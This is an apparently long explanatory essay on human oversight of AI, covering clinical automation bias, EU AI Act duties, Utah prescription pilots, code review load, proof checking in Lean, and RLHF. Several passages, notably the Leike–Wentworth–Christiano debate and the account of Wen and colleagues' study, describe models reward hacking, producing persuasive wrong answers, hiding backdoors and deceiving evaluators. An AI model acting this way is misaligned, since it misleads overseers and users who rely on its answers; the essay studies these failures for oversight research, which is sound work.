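
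In a real clinic, unlike in the laboratory, the physician could examine the patient and check other signs, which would help her catch errors. But she would also be busier, and an AI would probably fail more subtly than by getting everything wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that physicians also had trouble learning from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions.

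### When does a human reviewer improve the result?

In the first ten cases of the heart sound trial, the AI alone would have scored 90%, but the participants' review lowered that to 81%. In the other three sets of cases, the participants did better than the AI. Human review can therefore help or hurt, and some simple arithmetic shows when it does each.

As before, let *p* be the share of the AI's answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that the reviewer accepts and *f* the false positive rate. If there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one means giving the right one, and the final accuracy is

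*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*).

Review helps if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces, which means that (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) is greater than *p*(1 − *a*). Here *p* is the share of the AI's answers that are right, *f* is the share of wrong answers she fails to correct, and *a* is the share of right answers she keeps.

If participants caught 58% of the wrong advice in the first set, as they did in the last, they must also have overruled about 16% of the correct advice to end up at 81% accuracy. A reviewer with those two rates would raise accuracy to 74% for an AI that is right 60% of the time, but lower it to 83% for one that is right 95% of the time. Such a reviewer improves accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 78% of the time.

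Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a similar pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform the people alone when they were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The AIs in those experiments are now old. As models improve, reviewers will do harm on more tasks unless they also become more selective about when to overrule the AI.

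This is the basis of the case against keeping a human in the loop. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes physicians who dismiss correct suggestions in favour of their first impressions and accept wrong ones that fit them. But average accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. A reviewer who wrongly changes several correct answers on minor matters but stops one fatal dose is still worth having, even though she lowers the average. A reviewer may also know something the AI was not told, such as that the patient has stopped taking her tablets.

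Clinicians who work without AI can also miss disease that it would have helped them detect. HealthDay's *AI Enabled Stethoscope Detects More Valvular Heart Disease Cases* (2026) describes a study of 357 patients in which examinations with an AI-assisted stethoscope detected 92.3% of significant valve disease, compared with 46.2% for an ordinary stethoscope.

### When no single expert covers the question

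Even an alert, well-practiced reviewer may know only part of the subject. To advise the woman taking apixaban, someone has to weigh what a cardiologist knows about clots, what a surgeon knows about bleeding and what a kidney specialist knows about how fast her body clears the drug. If AI systems start answering questions that span many specialties, nobody may be able to tell whether an answer is right.

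Specialists who don't know the right answer may still be able to say that an answer is wrong. A cardiologist, for example, can be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such judgments alone.

Their method needs multiple-choice questions with *K* options and a specialist responsible for each option. For each question, the testers pick one specialist at random and ask her only whether the option in her field is correct. If she says no, she has ruled out a wrong option, and because the testers picked her at random, each wrong option was equally likely to be ruled out.

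The testers then look at what the AI answered. If it was right, its answer cannot be the one that the specialist ruled out. If it was wrong, it chose one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and there is a 1 in *K* − 1 chance that she ruled out that same option. So if the AI's accuracy is *A*, the rate *r* at which its answer is the one ruled out is

*r* = (1 − *A*) / (*K* − 1), which gives *A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*r*.

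Yin and colleagues write the accuracy as (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2), where *q* is the share of the AI's answers that avoid the ruled-out option. Since *q* is 1 − *r*, the two formulas are equivalent.

Suppose an AI diagnoses 300 patients, choosing each time between a heart, lung, bowel or nerve condition. Specialists then rule out one option for each patient, without having to make the correct diagnosis themselves. If they rule out the AI's diagnosis in 30 cases, *r* is 10% and the AI's estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%.

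This method is less precise than checking against known answers. With 300 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 80%, a margin twice as wide. Matching the precision of *n* known answers takes (1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) × *n* rulings-out, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the AI's accuracy. Here, that means about 1,160 rulings-out to match 300 known answers. The method becomes impractical with more options and a weaker AI. Yin and colleagues also tried it on company reports from 16 industries, where the AI was right only about a fifth of the time. By their formula, matching each known answer there takes roughly 70 rulings-out.

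On standard tests with fewer options, the estimates were close to the true values. For medical exam questions, the average estimate was 92.67%, compared with 92.66% from the full answer key. Yin and colleagues also used the estimates in place of an answer key to guide the automatic design of AI systems, which outperformed hand-designed ones.

But they generated every "no" from answer keys, so no human specialist could make a mistake. Such mistakes would distort the estimate most when the AI is accurate. If specialists in the four-option example wrongly said no to 10% of the conditions in their field, an AI that was 95% accurate would appear to be 86% accurate. Automation bias would push the estimate the other way. A specialist who knew the AI's diagnosis might hesitate to rule it out, which would make the AI look better than it is, so testers should keep its answer from her.

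The method also measures how often an AI is right, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer is right unless the specialist happens to rule that answer out. It is therefore more useful to someone deciding whether to approve a system than to someone using it.

### What the law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to competent people with the authority to carry it out. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) stresses that the overseer must be able to override the system, not just be present.

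These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, but an amending law in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety rules already cover, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

Ben Green objected to this kind of rule before the Act became law. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that they depend on abilities that people have repeatedly failed to show in experiments. Green also argued that such policies can make matters worse, because they reassure the public about a faulty system and leave front-line workers to take the blame. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that people can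 oversee it as planned, before it goes into use.

The heart sound trial supports Green on the main point. Participants could override the AI on every recording, but they still accepted 42% of its wrong answers in the last set. Telling them to "remain aware" of automation bias would not have shown them which answers to reject. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals, recommends set procedures for overriding the AI and displays that explain its reasoning. These may help, but the Columbia findings suggest that explanations can also increase deference.

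Article 14 does at least require effective oversight, which gives regulators a reason to ask for the evidence that Green wants. Regulators could instead rely less on the clinicians who use the AI. In The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholson Price proposes that regulators test how medical AI performs with minimal supervision by clinicians, and that experts then audit random samples of its work. This suits hospitals that are short of doctors, but an AI that has to work alone needs to be much better than one whose work is checked by a reliable reviewer.

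### Can organisations make overseers better?

Mitchell and colleagues share Green's doubts about present arrangements but want to support overseers rather than replace them. They write mainly about AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf, such as editing files or making payments, and ask for permission along the way. After enough requests, people click "approve" without reading. The proposed remedies fall into six groups:

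- *friction*, such as making overseers record their own view before they see the agent's, or check the facts before an irreversible step;
- *better-chosen decisions*, so that people handle what needs judgment and software does the mechanical checks;
- *monitoring of the overseers*, for example by tracking whether they spend less and less time on each approval;
- *training*, including regular practice without AI;
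- *workload limits*, such as breaks and rotation between tasks;
- *role design*, which means choosing overseers who know the subject, do not gain from approving the output and have no volume targets to meet.

The paper argues for these measures but did not test them. In the heart sound trial, half the participants recorded their own view first, and this did not improve their accuracy. It might still help preserve their skills, but a single session could not show that.

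A more promising idea is to plant known errors among the AI's outputs and count how many the overseer misses. Because the planted errors are known, the share that gets through directly estimates the false positive rate. If a hospital planted 50 errors and its reviewers accepted 20, the rate would be about 40%, give or take 14 percentage points. The estimate holds only for errors like the ones planted, and people can plant only the kinds of error they already know about. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse.

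They consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people a page to read, while people using an agent have to authorise a plan already under way, which is harder to follow. That is plausible, but some of their evidence for lasting mental decline comes from developers' own accounts and an early study of brain activity during essay writing, which is weak support for a claim about overseers in general.

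### Loosening review in stages

Utah is testing a gradual move from physicians reviewing every AI prescription to spot checks. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes a state-authorised pilot, announced by Nolla Health in October 2026, in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it. After that, until the pilot reaches 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage, physicians review a 10% sample each month, plus any case with a side effect or one that the system escalates. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

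Agreement is a weak test if physicians defer to the AI, because they would then also agree with its mistakes. A second reviewer helps most if the two reviewers err independently. In that case, if each accepted 42% of wrong prescriptions, as in the heart sound trial, both would accept about 17%. If both tended to accept the same plausible but wrong prescriptions, the figure could be as high as 42%.

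The safety target is also less demanding than it sounds. Even if none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as 3%. If the AI later wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten were unsafe, a random 10% sample would miss all ten about a third of the time. This may be acceptable for acne, since the treatments are low-risk and patients can often see a bad reaction themselves, but the same scheme would be much riskier for blood thinners.

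The state also gives the company a financial reason to find errors that the reviewing physicians miss. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's twelve-month *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause.

In an earlier pilot in the state, the rate at which physicians agreed with an AI depended on how agreement was counted. Doctronic uses the AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says physicians were to check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, in early results, the first physician agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended.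 A second physician reviewed the rest, and at least one of the two approved 97% of all the renewals. The AI would meet a 95% target only by the second measure. The second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, so a physician's disagreement does not show that the AI was wrong.

### More output than people can review

Even a capable overseer has limited time. Software companies have run into this limit early because AI now writes so much of their code. Programmers submit changes as *pull requests*, which a colleague traditionally reads before they go into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to double their output with AI.

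By the end, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages are shares of a growing total. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more careful reviewing in total than before. But the number that no human had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

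He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, and fixes were no more likely than new features to follow AI-written code. This is evidence that the company could manage with less human review, at least in the short run. However, neither measure would detect an undiscovered security hole or code that later proved hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and well equipped for it.

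*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that showed traces of AI, but this gap disappeared once the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", though, the human review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

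Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied AI-generated pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that most got no review, and that other AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. The people who took part were often giving the agent its next instructions rather than assessing its code, so a count of human comments can overstate how much checking people do.

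## When is an answer easier to check than to produce?

No company can have people read everything its AI writes, but reviewers might keep up if checking work took much less effort than producing it. Many plans for overseeing AI depend on this. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, defended the idea in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) under the heading "Evaluation is easier than generation". Checking is much easier than producing an answer for some questions, but not for others.

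### Finding factors and checking them

Someone looking for two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to give 8,051 could divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each larger prime in turn. They would fail 22 times before finding that 83 × 97 works. Checking that answer takes one multiplication. The check is the same if the person instead made a lucky guess or noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7).

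The gap in difficulty between finding a number's prime factors and checking them widens as the number grows. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking them takes a split second, as Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. Much of the internet's security relies on this difference.

An evaluator who can multiply has a false positive rate of zero on factoring questions, so every answer she accepts is right, however unreliable its source. If an AI found the factors only once in 100 tries, she would have to check about 100 answers on average to get a correct one.

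Computer scientists place problems like this in a class called *NP*. Roughly, a yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has some piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly, even for large cases. "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" is such a question, and 83 is the evidence. The class *P* contains the questions a computer can answer quickly without such evidence. Most computer scientists believe NP contains problems outside P, which would mean finding an answer can be far harder than checking one.

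Under this definition, only a "yes" answer is guaranteed to have evidence that can be checked easily. For example, the obvious way to check that 8,053 has no factors other than 1 and itself is to repeat the whole search, dividing by all 24 primes up to 89. Mathematicians know shortcuts for confirming that a number is prime, but many other claims that something doesn't exist have no known shortcut. A checker who can question whoever makes the claim can verify claims in a larger class, PSPACE. This result is one inspiration for having AIs debate.

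### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. There was no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). At five minutes a page, one mathematician would need about ten years of full-time work to read them.

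Alpöge instead released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. A program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from the axioms of mathematics by the rules of logic. People used to write such proofs by hand. Hales (2026) says in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

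Checking the Riemann proof took about a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified four things:

- the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis;
- the code compiles, as dozens of people had confirmed;
- the theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement, according to two separate comparison tools;
- the proof is valid, according to several independently written checkers.

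In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes running a separate check on university computers. The check showed that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added an extra assumption.

### What people still have to read

A proof checker guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people have to make sure that the statement means what they think it means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. Buzzard's two lines of Lean look like this theorem, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false even though Lean accepts it as well-formed.

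Lean would at least reject any proof of that false statement, but it doesn't protect against a true statement that is weaker than people assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but its headline theorem in Lean is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily have assumed that the check covered the main result.

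Someone also has to read the definitions in a formal proof. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry. To be sure that it proves the right thing, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have read them carefully. The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case because its statement takes only a few lines and mathematicians had already added it to Mathlib, Lean's shared library, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes.

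The checker can also be faulty. The Collatz conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" written with AI assistance. Lean's kernel and a separate checker called nanoda both accepted it, but it was wrong. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel lacked a check that would have caught the error, and that an unrelated bug let the disproof past an older version of nanoda. Another user then used the same gap in the kernel to "prove" a plain contradiction, which made the fault obvious. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

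In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Paulson doubted the value of second checkers because he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel had missed. De Moura answers that the false proof needed two different bugs to get through. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), he reports that Lean came with four extra checkers by October. One of them, con-leche, has been proved unable to accept a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent and the software that runs con-leche works properly. The Riemann proof also passed con-leche, so a repeat of the Collatz episode is very unlikely.

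Passing every check still doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a readable account. After two days, the draft had reached 265 pages. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other claims and proves none of them outright.

### Proofs about encryption

A large quantum computer could break encryption based on factoring, so governments and companies are moving to encryption based on *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a set of machine-checked results about lattices. The most prominent was a new quantum attack on some problems of the type that underlies two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

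Lean could confirm the theorems, but cryptographers had to judge whether anyone should stop using the standards. Some of them had received the results two weeks earlier. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explained that, against the current standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best older ones. It has an advantage only on much larger problems.

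An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that for a system of size *n*, the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and the new one takes 2 to the power of 100 × (log₂ *n*)². When *n* is 1,024, the old attack takes 2^1,024 steps and the new one takes 2^10,000, which is far more. When *n* is about a million, the old attack takes roughly 2^1,000,000 steps and the new one takes roughly 2^40,000, which is far fewer but still too many to carry out.

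The panel expected someone to improve the attack soon but could not say whether the improvements would ever threaten real systems. It advised continuing the move to the new standards, at the highest security level each application can support, and combining methods that rest on different mathematics. Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic also saw no real-world risk to today's security. A proof checker cannot assess these judgments about future research and the consequences of delay.

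Anthropic also reported finding no better attack on less structured lattice systems. The panel treated this, along with proofs that strengthen the theory behind those systems, as meaningful evidence that they are secure. A failed search is stronger evidence when the searcher is more capable, and no short calculation could confirm that a better attack doesn't exist.

### Where checking is as hard as producing, or harder

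The same difficulty affects any claim that something is absent, such as that a program has no security holes. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build although anyone can quickly see whether it works. Checking whether it is secure is harder, because one flaw is enough for an attacker, so a reviewer has to rule out all of them. If a program misbehaves for only one of the 4.3 billion values a 32-bit number can take, a reviewer who tries 10,000 values at random has about a 1 in 430,000 chance of finding it.

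A reviewer may find the flaw by reading the code, but only if they know what to look for. Leike mentions that a malicious AI could hide a backdoor in a model just by controlling the random numbers used to train it, and a reviewer who didn't know this trick would miss it. Leike adds that if the code is too dangerous to run before the review, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw.

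A formal proof can cover every possible input, as con-leche's does, but someone must first write down exactly what the program should do. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that writing this specification is often at least as much work as writing the program.

Other answers are hard to check because the results come late. Leike discusses a hypothetical AI that designs a drug without being able to explain why it works. A trial could test the drug but would miss any side effect that takes decades to appear. Sometimes people can see the result and still not know whether a particular piece of work was good. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. If it fails, a worker who built one small component can't tell whether that component was to blame.

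An answer can also pass a test without being right. Suppose someone asks for a program that recognises leap years and tests it on 2020, 2023 and 2024. A program that accepts every year divisible by four passes, but it gets 1900 wrong. A program that only stores the three expected answers also passes. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. The Collatz "disproof" likewise satisfied the checkers without disproving the conjecture.

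Fuzzy tasks have no agreed test. Leike's main evidence that people can still judge them comes from NeurIPS, a large AI conference that sent some papers to two separate committees. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet the committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept. But if each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time. At that acceptance rate, 77% agreement means that each committee would have rejected nearly half of the papers the other accepted. Agreement also doesn't show that either committee was right.

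### Partial checks

When a full check is impractical, people can do a *spot check*, closely examining a random sample of the work. This catches widespread errors much more reliably than rare ones. If 20 of the 100 steps in an argument are wrong, checking ten at random will catch at least one of them about 90% of the time. If only one step is wrong, the chance is 10%, and one wrong step can be enough to ruin the argument. The checker must also be able to recognise a wrong step.

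Tests cover more cases because a computer can run thousands of them. They show how a program behaves on the inputs somebody thought to try. Keeping some tests secret makes it harder for a program to pass by storing the answers, but secret tests also miss some inputs.

For advice about the future, people can ask for a probability and score it once the outcome is known. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an AI correctly estimates that an event has a 70% chance, it will average 0.21 by saying 70% but 0.27 by saying 95%. The score therefore penalises false confidence, unlike a rater who prefers confident answers.

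But scoring requires many forecasts with clear outcomes. By the usual sample-size formula, distinguishing an adviser who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 90% of the time takes about 200 forecasts from each. An adviser who forecasts next month's events well may not do as well on events 30 years away. And forecasts about the option someone didn't choose can't be scored, so the woman on apixaban will never learn what would have happened if she had stopped her pills a day earlier.

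### Leike and his critics

Leike was defending a plan to use AI for safety research, but the argument applies to any work that people hand over to AI. It depends on four premises:

1. People can usually judge work with less effort than it takes to do it.
2. This remains true when the AI has learned to produce whatever people approve of.
3. Where people struggle to judge, AI assistants can point out flaws for them to confirm.
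4. People can manage without whatever they still can't judge.

Leike argues that judging is usually easier than producing and gives everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. Wentworth thinks these examples are misleading because people mostly hand over work that is easy to judge. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth makes the same point about the complexity class NP, which by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Wentworth also believes that most household goods have defects that their owners never notice but would gladly have paid to avoid. One reader replied that researching popular products had mostly turned up clever features instead. Wentworth says the question is testable, but that a test would be expensive because someone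 would have to investigate many products in depth. Leike concedes that buyers can't tell whether a food supplement contains what its label claims, and that the market is full of bad ones.

The dispute is sharper over an AI that has learned to win approval. Wentworth observes that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that people don't need such a method, because they can send back any program they don't understand and ask for one that obviously stops. Wentworth answered that an adversary would look for programs that seem fine but aren't, and nobody would think to send those back. A commenter on Leike's earlier post *A minimal viable product for alignment* similarly objected that selecting whatever looks promising to a reviewer also selects whatever fools the reviewer.

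Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people can train an AI to solve a problem if they can verify the solution, but that otherwise training will reward the AI for exploiting flaws in their judgment. He imagines a foundation that runs a contest for essays on its own mistakes, where the judges always give the prize to someone who reassures them. An AI trained on their choices would learn to be reassuring. Leike accepts that optimizing too hard for any measure produces work that only looks good, and that deliberately deceptive work may be much harder to evaluate, but he expects imperfect measures to remain useful for a while.

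Christiano's answer relies on AI assistants. An expert may need weeks to find a security hole, but once someone points it out, others can usually confirm it quickly, if necessary by carrying out the attack. Christiano had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking malicious code and found the tricks fairly easy to recognise once explained. Another commenter objected that confirming many flaws never shows that none are left. Wentworth added that flaws too subtle to confirm would also be too subtle for Christiano to have noticed, and that juries hear both lawyers and still get cases wrong. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take ten or 100 hours to confirm, since these should turn up if flaws that are impossible to confirm are common.

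Much of the disagreement is about how good the checking has to be. Wentworth says that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. Christiano thinks a reasonable chance of catching bad work is enough to make delegation worthwhile. If each deception has a 10% chance of discovery, an AI that deceives people 20 times has only a 12% chance of never being caught, but an AI that deceives them once has a 90% chance. Christiano's standard therefore suits work where people can undo the damage from early failures, but is much less reassuring where a single failure would be disastrous.

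Leike's remaining safeguard is to discard whatever people can't evaluate, even if it is right. Suppose an AI writes a fast program that works only if a certain number is prime, and can't give evidence that it is. Leike would discard the program and accept a slower one. This is sensible when there is something to fall back on. The woman on apixaban has to decide about her pills before the operation even if she can't evaluate the chatbot's answer, so if she discards it, she needs to ask someone else.

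## What does an AI learn when the people training it misjudge its answers?

A patient can ignore advice she can't evaluate, but other people's judgments, including mistaken ones, have already shaped the model that gave it.

Suppose a rater marks the better answer in each of 100 pairs of answers to medical questions and gets 80 right. If the 20 errors follow no pattern, the best simple rule for a model to learn from these labels is to prefer the correct answer. That rule matches 80 labels, and the model could match the rest only by memorising them one by one, so it may become more accurate than the rater. But suppose the rater always picked the answer that sounded more confident, which happened to be correct 80 times. Then the rule "prefer the confident answer" matches all 100 labels. A model that learns this rule will repeat the rater's mistakes, and further training will reward it for sounding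 confident whether or not it is right.

A model might learn to exploit its evaluators' errors, or it might learn the task despite them. Experiments have produced both results.

### Three kinds of reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave the best-known evidence of exploitation, and the label Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used for each of three quantities helps to explain how it happens:

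- The *oracle reward* is what the developers really want, such as whether an answer is correct. Finding it out may take several experts with unlimited time.
- The *human reward* is the rating that an individual person gives in limited time.
- The *proxy reward* is the score that training actually uses. It usually comes from the model that learned to predict people's ratings, called the *reward model*.

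Training directly raises only the proxy reward, and developers hope the oracle reward will rise with it. But a proxy trained on people's ratings also picks up the raters' weaknesses, so a trick that earns a high score from the proxy may fool people as well. The human reward then rises, which looks like progress to the developers even if the oracle reward has not risen.

An invented example shows how this can happen even with a fairly good rater. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and the rater gives these 7 out of 10. Another 35% are plainly wrong and get 4. The last 5% are wrong but so persuasive that they get 9. The rater accepts any answer that scores at least 7. The model writes *n* answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest rating. It keeps a persuasive wrong answer if at least one of the *n* is persuasive and wrong, which has a chance of 1 − 0.95ⁿ. It keeps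 a plainly wrong answer only if all *n* are plainly wrong, which has a chance of 0.35ⁿ.

| Answers to choose from | Kept answer is right | Kept answer is wrong but persuasive | Average rating | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% | 6.1 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 81% | 14% | 7.2 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% | 40% | 7.8 | nearly 100% |
| 50 | 8% | 92% | 8.8 | nearly 100% |

Keeping the highest-rated of a few answers improves accuracy because it removes the plainly wrong ones. But with ten answers to choose from, the kept answer is no more accurate than one picked at random, and with 50 it is nearly always wrong, even though the average rating keeps rising. The false positive rate climbs from 12.5% to nearly 100% while the rater applies the same standard throughout, because the remaining errors are the ones the rater can't see.

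Accuracy collapses in this example because persuasive wrong answers score higher than right ones. If both scored 7 and the model broke ties at random, heavy selection would raise accuracy to 92% (60 ÷ 65), though nearly every remaining error would still get past the rater. RLHF doesn't keep only the best of *n* answers, but it makes highly rated kinds of answer more common, which has a similar effect. An AI judge with its own blind spots can be exploited in the same way.

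### Did RLHF make people worse evaluators?

Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a story or article, and argue for its choice. The texts averaged around 5,000 tokens. In the second, it wrote Python programs, which counted as correct if they passed all the tests for the problem, 34 on average.

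For the reading questions, the researchers tried two proxies. A "task-specific" reward model was trained to imitate people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and a "general" one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two models. For programming, the proxy was whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average.

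The researchers then hired 35 people to evaluate answers to the reading questions and ten students with programming experience to evaluate the code. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. For 250 questions per task, the evaluators judged answers from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them.

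| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers became hardly any more accurate. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so the rise means the wrong answers had become more convincing.

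The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it, so laziness doesn't explain the result. On the reading questions, the trained model was better at inventing evidence and at sticking to one line of argument, whereas the original version sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model's code was harder to read, so the programmers relied on their own tests, which it often passed. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original version's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its layout was clear enough for evaluators to find the error.

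Wen and colleagues also trained models on the oracle reward, which gives credit only for correct answers. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the effect.

### The missing stories

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll planned to build on this work, but while rerunning it they noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They traced this to the training code, which cut off each story after 482 tokens (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts, 2026). GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened stories, rated about 86 to 88% of the examples as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models saw only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, not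 the story.

Training could therefore hardly have taught the model to read better. Because the model usually had no way to find the right answer and the proxy couldn't recognise it, the model could only learn to make its answers sound right.

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward. Under roughly the original conditions, they reproduced the original result: the proxy reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. Then they replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, gave both the model and the reward model the full stories, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% (36% to 70% in their appendix), whereas in the original study it fell from about 52% to 50%.

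To see which change mattered, they cut the stories again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so most of the gain came from the full stories. Even with the cut stories, though, accuracy didn't fall as the proxy reward rose, so the decline in the original study may have depended partly on the older model or on the lack of a reasoning step. They didn't test those two separately.
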